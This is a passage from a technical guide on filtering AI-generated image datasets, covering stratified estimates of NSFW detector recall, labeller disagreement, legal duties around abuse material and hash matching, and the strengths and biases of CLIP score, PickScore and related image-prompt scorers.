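- base rate = (*H* + *M*) / (*F* + *U*)
- false positive rate = (*F* − *H*) / (*F* + *U* − *H* − *M*)

In the example pool, the detector flags 2,380 images. Suppose the team labels 500 of them and 2,000 of the others, and finds about as many unsuitable images as one would expect:

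| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Images in the pool | 2,380 | 97,620 |
| Images labelled | 500 | 2,000 |
| Pool images per labelled image | 4.76 | 48.81 |
| Unsuitable images in the sample | 294 | 12 |
| Estimated unsuitable images in the pool | 1,399 | 586 |

The estimated recall is 1,399 / (1,399 + 586), or 70%. Without the scaling it would be 294 / 306, or 96%. That figure is too high because the team labelled about one in five of the flagged images but only one in 49 of the unflagged ones.

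The 12 missed images also limit how precisely the team can know the recall. For a small count, the Wilson interval is a good choice. If *p* is the share found in a sample of *n* images, the 95% interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For 12 out of 2,000, this gives 0.34% to 1.05%, which means 335 to 1,021 missed images in the pool and a recall of 58% to 81%. The calculation leaves out the uncertainty in the number of correct flags, which is much smaller.

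Sampling the two groups separately mainly improves the estimate of precision. A simple random sample of 2,500 images would give a similar interval for recall, but it would contain only about 60 flagged images, so the uncertainty in precision would be about ±12 percentage points instead of ±4.

A team can estimate recall more precisely by sampling more heavily from images that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 500 of the 600 missed images are among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged ones. Labelling 1,000 of those and 1,000 of the rest would reduce the standard error of the estimated number missed by about a third, with no extra labelling. The low-scoring images still need a separate random sample, because a detector can give a very low score to an explicit image such as a painted nude.

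The team should save each labelled image with its score and the number of pool images it represents. It can then estimate the error rates at other thresholds from the same labels.

### DiffusionDB: recall of 97% or 30%

Wang, Montoya and colleagues (2022) published a check of this type on generated images in *DiffusionDB*. Their dataset contains 14 million images that users of a public chat server made with Stable Diffusion. The detector gave each image a probability for each of five classes, and the NSFW score was the sum of the probabilities for hentai, sexual and porn. They flagged images that scored above 0.5.

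Few images scored that high, so Wang and colleagues labelled 5,000 images, half flagged and half unflagged. They report a precision of 0.315 and a recall of 0.9722 in this sample. After they corrected for the sampling, recall was 0.3037.

They published these ratios but not the counts behind them, so the counts and rates in the next four paragraphs are derived from the ratios.

A precision of 0.315 among 2,500 flagged images means about 788 correct flags. A recall of 0.9722 then implies 22 or 23 unsuitable images among the 2,500 unflagged ones. (No whole numbers match both ratios exactly, so the halves were probably not quite equal.) For recall to fall to 0.3037, the number of missed images has to rise to

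788 × (1 / 0.3037 − 1) ≈ 1,800

This is about 80 times the number in the sample, so the dataset must have about 80 unflagged images for every flagged one.

| | In the labelled sample | Scaled to 80 unflagged images per flagged one |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, unsuitable | 788 | 788 |
| Flagged, suitable | 1,712 | 1,712 |
| Unflagged, unsuitable | 22 or 23 | about 1,800 |
| Unflagged, suitable | about 2,477 | about 199,000 |

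The last column gives a base rate of 1.3% and a false positive rate of 0.85%. Although the detector wrongly flags fewer than one in a hundred suitable images, about two thirds of the images it flags are suitable.

The corrected recall is a rough estimate because it depends on so few missed images. Relabelling one of them would move the recall by about one percentage point. The Wilson interval for 22 or 23 out of 2,500 gives a recall between about 22% and 40%, and even the top of that range is far below 97%.

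The same correction had less effect on the detector that Wang and colleagues used for prompts, lowering its recall from 0.9565 to 0.6661. Unflagged prompts outnumbered flagged ones by only about 11 to 1, which is also a derived figure.

This detector's recall on generated images in general may differ from 30%. The server banned NSFW images, and Stable Diffusion's own filter blurred those it detected. This removed many of the easy cases and left the detector to find what the moderators and the filter had missed. Wang and colleagues also gave every blurred image a score of 2.0, but don't make clear whether these images counted as flagged in the check. If they did, the precision is hard to interpret, because nobody can tell what a strongly blurred image shows.

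### mOSCAR: no unsuitable images in 1,000

Futeral, Zebaze and colleagues (2024) checked a filter on web pages for *mOSCAR*, a dataset of 1.15 billion images from 303 million documents. They flagged an image only if two detectors agreed: a small five-class network, which they had found to be gender-biased, and NudeNet, which often wrongly flagged images without people. They then removed every document that contained a flagged image, which removed 0.5% of all images.

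They then looked at 1,000 of the removed images and found that 63.4% were NSFW (95% confidence interval about 60% to 66%). This is twice the precision in DiffusionDB, but the two figures measure different things. The other 36.6% includes harmless pictures that were removed only because they were on the same page as a flagged one, so the detectors' own precision may be higher. The 63.4% figure is more useful for judging how much harmless material the filter removes, because it takes those pictures into account.

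Futeral and colleagues also looked at 1,000 of the remaining images and found no NSFW content. When a random sample of *n* images contains no unsuitable ones, the true share could still be as high as about 3/*n* (a one-sided 95% limit). For 1,000 images, that limit is 0.3%, or almost 3.5 million images in a dataset of 1.15 billion.

The unsuitable images the filter caught made up about 0.32% of the pool (63.4% of 0.5%). If another 0.3% remained, its recall would be just over 50%. The check is therefore compatible with any recall from about 50% to 100%. Confirming a recall of at least 90% would take a clean sample of roughly 8,500 images.

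The 3/*n* rule also applies to false positives. Most of the detectors that Zhu and colleagues tested flagged none of 200 harmless control images, but their false positive rates could still be 1.5%. At that rate, a detector would wrongly remove 1,470 of 98,000 suitable images.

### Why published accuracy does not carry over

Precision depends on the base rate, as the first table shows, and the base rate is usually much higher in benchmarks than in an ordinary pool. Recall and the false positive rate don't depend directly on the base rate, but they do vary with the kind of images in the pool. In the benchmark by Qu and colleagues, Q16, the CLIP-based detector for disturbing content, had an F1 of 0.64 for hateful images from the web and 0.34 for generated ones. Part of the drop may come from a difference in base rate between the two sets, since F1 also depends on it.

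A new generator can change the base rate even if the prompts stay the same. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* compares seven generators on long, detailed prompts written to provoke unsafe images. A commercial moderation service flagged 20% and 28% of the images from two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5, and 30% to 61% of those from five multimodal language models that can generate images.

The Stable Diffusion models looked safer partly because their images often didn't match the prompt. In a separate test with 50 prompts from 4chan, one model produced garbled pictures or plain text 80% of the time and the other 66%, compared with at most 4.5% for the other models tested. The moderation service classified nearly all of the garbled pictures as safe. A team that switches to a better generator may therefore get more unsuitable images from prompts that caused few problems before. The effect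 is presumably smaller for ordinary prompts.

A team should repeat the measurement whenever it changes the generator, the mix of prompts or the detector. Old labels can still be used to compare detectors on the old images, but they can't provide the error rates for a new pool of images.

### Measure each group separately

A low overall false positive rate can hide a much higher rate in one group, such as the swimwear pictures in the earlier example or the safe images of women in the audit by Leu and colleagues. A sample of flagged images can show that many false positives are swimwear pictures, but to calculate a rate, the team also needs to know how many suitable swimwear pictures there were before filtering. The easiest way to measure the rate is to sample directly from the group before filtering. For generated images, the team can find the group by searching the prompts for words such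 as "beach" or "bikini". With 200 suitable images from the group, a measured rate of 25% has an interval of about 20% to 31%. With only 30 images, the true rate could still be almost 10% even if the team found no errors.

Groups also have to be fairly narrow, because a single error rate for "art" can hide large differences between kinds of art. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tests three NSFW detectors on two collections of artistic nudity, one of contemporary works by artists whose art had been censored and one of nudes from the online collection WikiArt. All three detectors wrongly flagged a significantly larger share of the contemporary works. Some of the difference probably comes from how those works were chosen, since platforms may use similar detectors to decide what to censor.

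### How far labellers disagree

The calculations above treat the human label as the truth, but people often disagree about what is unsafe. How much they disagree depends on the images and the question they are asked. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, two labellers reached a kappa of 0.79 on 400 generated images, compared with 0.47 in UnsafeBench.

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) studied this disagreement with a dataset called DIVE. The researchers recruited 637 people from 30 groups, defined by combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, to rate 1,000 generated images together with their prompts. People from 20 to 30 of the groups rated each pair on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "completely harmful". Agreement was only 0.24 on a scale similar to kappa's.

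That figure is too low for an ordinary pool, because Rastogi and colleagues deliberately chose pairs that earlier raters had disagreed on. Nearly half the pairs also concerned bias and stereotypes, which most NSFW detectors are not designed to detect. The 0.24 is closer to what a team should expect for its borderline cases.

Ratings differed modestly between groups. When asked how harmful an image was to them, women gave a higher score than men with a probability of 0.55, and Black raters gave a higher score than White raters with a probability of 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. These probabilities fell to 0.52 and 0.53 when the question was how harmful other people would find the image. For a filter, the second question is probably closer to what the team wants to know.

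Rastogi and colleagues also simulated panels of five raters from one group. Panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 of the 450 bias pairs that panels of other raters considered safe. So the choice of labellers can change the final label on about 6% of such images.

A detector and human raters can also flag similar shares of images but disagree about which ones are unsafe. Raters trained in a safety policy called 24% of the DIVE pairs unsafe, ShieldGemma called 25% unsafe and LlavaGuard 34%, but only 9% were called unsafe by all three. A team that compares only the overall flag rates of its detector and labellers could easily conclude, wrongly, that the two agree.

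Labelling mistakes distort the results most among the unflagged images, because each labelled image represents many unlabelled ones. If labellers in the example wrongly call 1% of the suitable unflagged images unsuitable, that adds about 970 false misses to the 600 real ones, and the measured recall falls from 70% to 47%. Rechecking every image labelled unsuitable in the unflagged sample takes only minutes, because there are so few. Reviewers should use the same written definition and ignore the detector's decision.

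Where labellers really disagree, the team can calculate recall and precision twice, once counting an image as unsuitable if any labeller says so and once only if most do. If the two results differ a lot, the team should improve its definition of "unsuitable" before comparing detectors. A small language model can't yet replace a varied group of labellers, though a larger one may do better. When Rastogi and colleagues asked a Gemma model with four billion parameters to rate images as a member of a given group, its scores correlated at only about 0.23 with that group's ratings.

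### Material that nobody may collect for a test

A team must not generate, collect or open suspected child sexual abuse material to measure a detector's recall. The US and many other countries forbid generating it for any purpose, according to MIT IMES's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*. Some US states, such as Arkansas, make an exception for testing, but Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* notes that these exceptions don't protect against stricter federal law.

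The government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that creating or possessing such images is illegal in the UK, even if they are AI-generated. The Act lets a minister authorise particular organisations to test AI systems. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) described this as a defence for authorised testers that further regulations would have to create. A dataset team without authorisation can't rely on the defence.

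The legal limit also covers some other pornography. According to IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* (2026), possessing certain images of strangulation, suffocation or simulated incest became an offence in England and Wales in November 2026. A team there should get legal advice before it stores rejected images for testing, because they could include some of these.

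Hash matching can detect known abuse images without anyone on the team having to look at them. Software computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of each file and compares it with the hashes of images that specialists have already confirmed as abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, has a list of more than three million such hashes and recommends using it to keep known material out of training data, according to its report *AI-generated child sexual abuse*. A team should run this check before it draws any sample for labelling.

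Matches then go to the responsible authority. US companies must report suspected material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), as The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) notes. Amazon found hundreds of thousands of matches in its training data in 2025. It removed the material before training but did not tell child safety officials where the material came from, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026). NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counts 1.1 million reports from Amazon's AI services that contained no actionable information. A team that records the source of every file can send a more useful report.

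Hash matching can't catch newly generated abuse material, because the images aren't on any list, and ordinary NSFW detectors don't reliably catch it either. *Safety by Design One Year of Progress*, from the child-safety organisation Thorn, warns that general adult-content filters may miss signals specific to abuse material. Futeral and colleagues used Thorn's specialised classifier with a low threshold of 0.4, to miss as little as possible, and it removed 0.07% of their images. A team can report its removal rate, but it can't measure the classifier's recall itself and should say so next to its other error rates.

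A labeller may still come across a suspicious image. The written instructions should tell labellers to stop, not to copy or forward the file, and to contact the person who handles legal reports.

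## How CLIP score and PickScore rate an image against its prompt

An image can pass every NSFW detector and still show three dogs when the prompt specified four. To find such images, teams compare each image with its prompt using an alignment score, such as CLIP score, or a preference score, such as PickScore. Each score is a single number. CLIP score comes from a model trained on web captions and PickScore from one trained on people's choices between images, so the two make different mistakes.

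### The CLIP score

The best-known alignment score comes from *CLIPScore* (2021), which proposed it for grading image captions. Earlier metrics compared a caption with several that people had written for the same picture. CLIPScore needs only the picture and the caption, so it also works for generated images, which have no human captions. For a text vector *c* and an image vector *v*, *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives the formula as

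CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(*c*, *v*), 0)

CLIPScore replaces negative cosine similarities with 0 and multiplies the rest by 2.5, which only changes the scale. A cosine similarity of 0.30 becomes a CLIPScore of 0.75, while tools that multiply the cosine by 100 would report 30 for the same image and prompt. Different versions of CLIP also give different similarities for the same pair, so reusing a published threshold requires knowing both the scale and the CLIP version.

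CLIP score agreed with human ratings of captions better than older metrics did. It did well on clip art and on alt-text, the short descriptions that websites attach to images. It was weaker on news captions, which often depend on facts that the picture doesn't show.

### Word order, position and number

CLIP turns a whole prompt into a single vector. That vector captures which things the prompt mentions much better than how they relate to each other, so "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" have similar vectors. Researchers call this the bag-of-words effect.

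Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, measured the effect by giving each scorer one image with two captions, one right and one wrong. They counted how often the right caption scored higher. Guessing would give 50%. Both captions are scored against the same image, so its attractiveness can't affect the result.

| Test | What is wrong in the wrong caption | CLIP's accuracy |
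|---|---|---|
| SugarCrepe, add | An extra object or attribute | 89.9% |
| SugarCrepe, replace | A different object or attribute | 85.4% |
| SugarCrepe, swap | Two objects have exchanged attributes | 71.9% |
| Winoground | The same things in a different arrangement | 55.4% |
| CVBench, relation | The spatial relation | 53.5% |
| WhatsUp | The position, such as below instead of above | 48.9% |
| CVBench, count | The number of objects | 57.8% |
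| CountBench | The number of objects, up to ten | 82.6% |

CLIP does well when the wrong caption names something that isn't in the picture, but it scores close to chance on arrangement and position. A filter based on the CLIP score should therefore remove most pictures of the wrong animal, but it will let through many in which the right animals stand in the wrong places. The two counting tests give different results, possibly because the wrong numbers in one of them are easier to rule out.

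### The 77-token limit

CLIP's text network accepts at most 77 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Two of them mark the start and end of the text, which leaves 75 for the prompt, or roughly 55 to 60 English words. Most software cuts off anything longer without a warning. If a prompt describes a street for 60 words and then adds a red bicycle, a picture without the bicycle gets the same score as if the prompt had never mentioned it.

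Many recent datasets use long prompts. The Fine-T2I pipeline, for instance, wrote a longer version of every prompt. PickScore has the same token limit as CLIP score because it uses the same type of text network. A team can count the tokens in its prompts before choosing a scorer, and can score a long prompt sentence by sentence. A sentence about one small detail may still get a low score, because the image vector describes the whole picture.

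### How Pick-a-Pic collected people's choices

In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app that generated images for anyone who logged in with a Gmail or Discord account. A user typed a prompt, saw two images, and chose the better one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one and the user chose again, until they changed the prompt. In a pilot, the team had also tried showing four images at a time and two images without ties, but two images with ties gave the best agreement between raters and kept users most engaged.

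The experiments in the paper use 583,747 training examples, each with a prompt, two images and the user's judgment. They come from 37,523 prompts and 4,375 users, an average of about 16 examples per prompt and 133 per user. The winning image stayed on the screen, so many examples share an image with the one before. The dataset therefore holds less independent information than the same number of unrelated examples would.

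All the images came from generators of 2022 and early 2023: Stable Diffusion 2.1, early variants of Stable Diffusion XL, and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, which is Stable Diffusion 1.5 with extra training. The app also varied the guidance scale, a setting that controls how strongly the generator follows the prompt.

Kirstain and colleagues wanted real users because a paid worker doesn't know what the writer of a prompt had in mind. They limited each user to 1,000 interactions at first, and banned people who judged implausibly fast or ran several copies of the app at once.

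### Unsuitable images in Pick-a-Pic

The app blocked prompts that contained phrases from an NSFW list. The team also banned users who generated NSFW content, and it filtered the collected prompts again. It acknowledged that some NSFW images and prompts remained.

Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Is What You Ask for What You Get?*, later drew ten random samples of 1,000 examples from the training set. They kept the image that the user had preferred from each example and used a vision model to list what it showed. They found pornography, sexualised pictures of women and girls, and child sexual abuse material. The prompts they published for such images, including "Japanese redhead woman", did not ask for this content. A list of forbidden phrases checks only the prompt, so it could not catch these images.

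A team can run PickScore without downloading Pick-a-Pic. Anyone who downloads the images, for example to train a new scorer, should run hash matching before opening any of them.

The audit also matters to people who only use the score, because it covered images that users had chosen, and training raises the score of a chosen image relative to the rejected one. PickScore may therefore rate an explicit image above a harmless one for some ordinary prompts. Magid and colleagues did not measure the scores, so it isn't known how often this happens, but PickScore can't replace an NSFW detector.

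### PickScore's formula and training loss

PickScore keeps the structure of CLIP. Kirstain and colleagues started from CLIP-H, a large open version, and continued its training on the users' choices. For a prompt *x* and an image *y*, the score is

*s*(*x*, *y*) = *E*_txt(*x*) · *E*_img(*y*) · *T*

*E*_txt and *E*_img are the text and image networks. The first dot is the dot product of their output vectors, and *T* is a single learned number. The published code scales both vectors to length 1 first, so PickScore is their cosine similarity multiplied by *T*.

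During training, the model scores the two images that a user saw for one prompt. It converts these scores, *s*₁ and *s*₂, into a predicted probability that the user preferred the first image:

*p̂*₁ = exp(*s*₁) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂))

The probability for the second image is *p̂*₂ = 1 − *p̂*₁. If the first image scores 21 and the second scores 20, *p̂*₁ is 73%. It is 88% if the first image scores 2 points higher, and 50% if the scores are equal.

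The user's verdict becomes a pair of target values, *p*₁ and *p*₂. They are 1 and 0 if the user chose the first image, 0 and 1 for the second, and 0.5 each for a tie. The loss measures how far the prediction is from the target:

*L* = *p*₁(log *p*₁ − log *p̂*₁) + *p*₂(log *p*₂ − log *p̂*₂)

A term with *p* = 0 counts as zero. With scores of 21 and 20, the loss is 0.31 if the user chose the first image, 1.31 if the user chose the second, and 0.12 for a tie. Training adjusts both networks to lower the average loss. An example gets less weight if its prompt appears in many examples, so that a few popular prompts don't dominate.

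Training took less than an hour on eight graphics cards. It ran for 4,000 steps of 128 examples each, slightly less than one pass through the data.

### Why the scores have no common level across prompts

Suppose someone adds a number *k* to the score of every image for one prompt. The predicted probability becomes

exp(*s*₁ + *k*) / (exp(*s*₁ + *k*) + exp(*s*₂ + *k*))

Since exp(*s* + *k*) = exp(*s*) × exp(*k*), the factor exp(*k*) appears in every term and cancels, so the probability and the loss don't change. This is true for any *k*, and *k* can be different for every prompt.

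The users' choices therefore determine how far apart two images for the same prompt should score, but not whether one prompt's images should score higher than another's. In the finished model, each prompt's overall score level comes from CLIP's original weights and from side effects of the training. Because users never compared images across prompts, nothing in the training corrected a level that was too high or too low.

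Here are made-up scores for two prompts with five images each:

| Image | "A red apple on a white table" | "Flat icon of a fox asleep behind a fence" |
|---|---|---|
| Good match | 22.6 | 19.3 |
| Good match | 22.1 | 19.0 |
| Good match | 21.8 | 18.6 |
| Poor match | 20.7 | 17.5 |
| Poor match | 20.4 | 17.1 |

Within each prompt, every good image scores higher than every poor one. But a threshold of 20 keeps all five apples, including the two poor ones, and removes all five foxes, including the three good ones. Adding 3 to every fox score would leave the training loss unchanged and put all the foxes above the threshold. If the same thing happened with most icon prompts, the filter would remove icons rather than bad images. The overall retention rate in this example is 50%, which wouldn't look suspicious. Ranking the images within each prompt avoids the problem.

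*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that when a model trained on pairs scores a written answer, the score can't be read as a probability and needs a separate calibration step before it can be used to accept or reject the answer. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) notes that many image scorers also learn from pairs but then have to score single images.

Measured scores vary a great deal between prompts. In *Naïve PAINE*, Kim, Thai and colleagues (2026) generated 20 images for each of 50 Pick-a-Pic prompts with several generators. The average PickScore depended more on the prompt than on the generator. Kim and colleagues interpret this as some prompts being harder than others, which is probably part of the explanation. If the only cause were that PickScore rates some prompts higher regardless of image quality, every generator would have nearly the same pattern of high- and low-scoring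 prompts, but the patterns matched only loosely. Either cause makes a global threshold remove more images from low-scoring prompts, but only the second makes it remove good images while keeping worse ones from other prompts.

Newer scores show similar differences. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, trained a preference score that also learns from pairs with the same prompt. They used it to rate images from 11 generators, with 1,000 prompts in each of 12 categories. Images from FLUX.1-dev averaged 11.70 for characters and 9.39 for design, a gap slightly larger than the overall one between FLUX.1-dev and the older Stable Diffusion XL. When the team used an aesthetic score to select photographs for their dataset, they took the top 10% of each category because some categories, such as products, tend to score lower.

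More data of the same type wouldn't fix the levels. Kirstain and colleagues also tried a loss that compared each prompt's images with images made for other prompts, but accuracy fell to 65.2%. The constant still cancels in that loss, because every score in a comparison uses the same prompt. Fixing the levels would take comparisons between different prompts. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), the theory allows these, and under some assumptions they make the labels more informative.

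The argument applies less strictly to the plain CLIP score, because CLIP's original training also compared each image with many captions, and adding a constant to one caption's scores would have changed the loss. Average CLIP scores can still differ between kinds of prompt, so they are worth checking too.

### How often PickScore agrees with users

Kirstain and colleagues tested PickScore on 500 examples, each with a prompt from a different user. A scorer predicts a tie when its two probabilities differ by less than a threshold, which the team tuned for each scorer on 500 other examples. The scorer gets one point if it predicts the user's verdict, half a point if only one of the verdict and the prediction is a tie, and nothing otherwise.

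| Rater | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PickScore | 70.5% |
| Human annotators | 68.0% |
| HPS, another preference score | 66.7% |
| ImageReward, another preference score | 61.1% |
| CLIP-H | 60.8% |
| Aesthetic score | 56.8% |
| Chance | 56.8% |

Chance is probably above 50% because of ties. A scorer that always predicts a tie gets a full point for every tie and half a point for every other example. If about 14% of the examples were ties, it would score 56.8%.

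PickScore's accuracy is 2.5 percentage points higher than that of human annotators, a difference of 12 to 13 examples out of 500, which is within sampling error. Kirstain and colleagues call this result superhuman, but the annotators were the team's friends and colleagues, who had to guess a stranger's taste. PickScore therefore predicts a user's choice about as well as another person who sees only the prompt and the two images. Stability AI, one of the partners, gives the accuracy as 70.2% in its announcement, *Pick-a-Pic*.

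PickScore is most useful for choosing among images for one prompt, which is what it was trained to do. In another experiment, PickScore and CLIP-H each selected one of 100 generated images for each of 100 prompts. People preferred PickScore's selection in 71.3% of the comparisons.

Its selection also had the higher aesthetic score for 68.5% of the prompts. Kirstain and colleagues note that PickScore often chooses a more attractive image than CLIP-H does, sometimes one that is less faithful to the prompt. This tendency seems to come partly from the users' own choices. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares users' choices in a later version of Pick-a-Pic with those of a vision-language model. The users gave more weight to photorealism, even when the image missed some of the style the prompt asked for.

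A high PickScore means that users would probably prefer the image to another one for the same prompt, which is weaker evidence that every detail is right. If a prompt asks for a blue vase and the filter keeps a beautiful picture of a green one, the next model trained on these images learns from a wrong caption.

### ImageReward and the HPS family

Other preference scores are trained the same way, but with different people, images and base models. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) describes several of them. ImageReward was trained on about 137,000 comparisons by annotators who judged prompt match, image quality and harmlessness, so it emphasizes the prompt more than PickScore does. It builds on BLIP, which combines image and text features before producing a score, whereas CLIP keeps them separate until the final comparison. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026)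 also describes this difference. The difference may explain why ImageReward reached 83.9% when Su and colleagues swapped attributes between objects, compared with 71.9% for CLIP and 64.9% for PickScore.

The first Human Preference Score (HPS) came from about 25,000 choices on Stability AI's Discord server. HPSv2 used 798,000 choices, and both versions build on CLIP. HPSv3 replaces CLIP with a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model. Its dataset, HPDv3, contains 1.17 million choices and covers newer generators as well as real photographs. Most pairs received verdicts from 9 to 19 people. HPSv3 also gives each image a range of likely scores instead of a single number, which makes training less sensitive to doubtful verdicts.

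A scorer's rank depends on the test. These are the shares of human choices that each one predicted, as Ma, Shui and colleagues report them:

| Scorer | ImageReward's test | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-H | 57.1% | 60.8% | 65.1% | 48.6% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 61.1% | 74.0% | 58.6% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 70.5% | 79.8% | 65.6% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 63.8% | 83.3% | 65.3% |
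| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

PickScore beats ImageReward and HPSv2 on Pick-a-Pic, but HPSv2 is the best of the three on HPDv2, its own dataset. HPSv3 leads in every column of this table, including Pick-a-Pic, which suggests a real improvement. Its 11-point lead over PickScore on HPDv3 probably comes partly from training on the same kind of data.

*ImageReward* (2023) reports a smaller gap between scorers. Each scorer chose the best of 64 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and people compared that choice with an ordinary image from the same generator. They preferred ImageReward's choice 73% of the time, PickScore's 72% and HPS's 67%.

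The size of a score gap is more informative for some scorers than for others. In *MJ-Bench* (2024), PickScore separated the preferred image from the rejected one by a larger margin than HPS v2.1 did. HPS v2.1 was more accurate overall, but lost much of its accuracy when the test required a larger gap between the two images' scores.

### VQAScore and vision-language judges

*Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) describes VQAScore as the probability that a vision-language model assigns to the answer "Yes" when asked whether an image shows the prompt. The score isn't learned from preferences, and it rates each image from 0 to 1 without comparing it to another image. A score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean that 80% of such images match the prompt, unless someone has checked this against human labels.

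A vision-language model can also judge images in words. The user can show it two images and ask which is better, or give it one image and a checklist, as Fine-T2I did. A checklist separates faults that a preference score combines into one number. If the prompt asks for four dogs and the image shows three, the checklist records the wrong count, so a later reader can see why the image was rejected.

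### Tests on newer generators

PickScore's 70.5% accuracy was measured on images from generators that few people still use. The main test with newer images is *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, by Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025). It includes 1,000 pairs of images from generators of 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-image-1, Imagen 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Stable Diffusion 3.5. Three professional annotators judged each pair without knowing which generator had made the images. A scorer's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it rates the majority's choice higher, and guessing would give about 50%.

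| Scorer | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 51.0% |
| ImageReward | 54.0% |
| HPSv2 | 54.7% |
| VQAScore, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.3% |
| PickScore | 58.6% |
| HPSv3 | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, an open vision-language model, as judge | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 as judge | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro as judge | 74.4% |

With 1,000 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so PickScore, VQAScore and HPSv3 are too close to rank. CLIPScore did no better than guessing. Human annotators agreed with one another more than 90% of the time.

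Hu and colleagues suggest that the older scores do badly because they were trained on images from much weaker generators. Early generators often made obvious mistakes, so a scorer could rank many pairs correctly by detecting them. But two images from a recent generator may differ only in a line of text or the position of a hand.

These figures are lower than a team should expect on an ordinary pool, because Hu and colleagues removed easy cases before annotation by dropping every pair on which nine vision-language models nearly all agreed. After annotation, they also removed pairs on which people disagreed, which inflates the human figure. The ranking is therefore more useful than the exact percentages. Vision-language judges that did well in the test also selected better images when choosing from eight candidates.

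A team filtering images usually makes several candidates for a prompt with one model, so accuracy on pairs from the same generator matters most. These pairs are harder to judge, and Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 70.4% of them, compared with 79.7% of pairs from different generators. Qwen3-VL-32B agreed on 59.1% and 71.0%, respectively. Hu and colleagues don't give this breakdown for PickScore, but if it follows the same pattern, its accuracy on same-generator pairs is below 58.6%.

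### Human taste and visual understanding

The caption tests by Su and colleagues show a different weakness. They ran the preference scores on the same one-image, two-caption tests as CLIP:

| Scorer | Arrangement (Winoground) | Position (WhatsUp) | Number (CVBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 54.6% | 50.6% | 52.8% |
| ImageReward | 56.8% | 52.0% | 55.6% |
| HPSv2 | 54.2% | 50.0% | 56.2% |
| HPSv3 | 66.9% | 85.9% | 62.7% |
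| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, probability of "Yes" | 83.4% | 97.0% | 70.5% |

PickScore did not learn to recognise position or number from the half a million choices it was trained on. It averaged 63.8% across all eight tests, compared with 68.2% for CLIP. This may be because two images for one prompt usually differ in many ways. If the more accurate image is also the sharper one, a scorer can predict the user's choice from sharpness without counting objects.

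HPSv3 does better than the older scores, but worse than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no preference training. Su and colleagues conclude that learning preferences damaged the vision-language model's existing abilities. They treat Qwen2.5-VL-7B as HPSv3's starting model, but Ma, Shui and colleagues name its predecessor, Qwen2-VL-7B, so part of the gap could come from the difference between the two versions. Su and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-2B, on ImageReward's data, and its visual understanding fell too. Changing only a small part of the model's weights made little difference. This experiment supports their conclusion regardless of which model HPSv3 started from.

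Su and colleagues propose a remedy called CrossPairs, which adds training pairs with one image and two captions, one correct and one slightly wrong. These pairs made up about a quarter of their training data. The resulting model predicted human choices on ImageReward's test about as well as HPSv3 and did much better on the caption tests. They also used scorers to select the best of 50 images generated by FLUX.1-Schnell on GenEval, a test of objects, colours, positions and numbers. The new scorer's selections were correct 78.1% of the time, compared with 75.7% for the next best scorer.

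CrossPairs may also reduce the problem with score levels. When training compares two captions for the same image, a constant added to one caption's scores no longer cancels out, so some wrong levels are penalised, but only for captions that could plausibly describe the same image. Su and colleagues did not test whether scores for unrelated prompts, such as an apple and a fox, become comparable.

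## Which people and styles the scores favour

Developers use alignment, preference and aesthetic scores to measure how good a picture is, but a score can also rise or fall with the gender, race or looks of the person in it, or with the picture's style. A filter that uses such a score then removes pictures of some groups more often than equally good pictures of others. Three audits have looked for these effects. The first tested PickScore and five other scores on pictures of people, the second measured what a CLIP filter removed from a web dataset, and the third examined LAION's aesthetic score.

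### Raising a score by changing the starting noise

Many image generators start from random noise and turn it into a picture. The same prompt with the same noise gives the same picture, and slightly different noise gives a slightly different one. *Bias at the End of the Score* uses this to find out what a score rewards. The researchers generated a picture, calculated which small change to the noise would raise its score fastest, made that change and generated the picture again. Each step follows the rule

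new ε = ε + η × ∇[*K*(ε) + λ × *R*(*G*(ε, *p*), *p*)]

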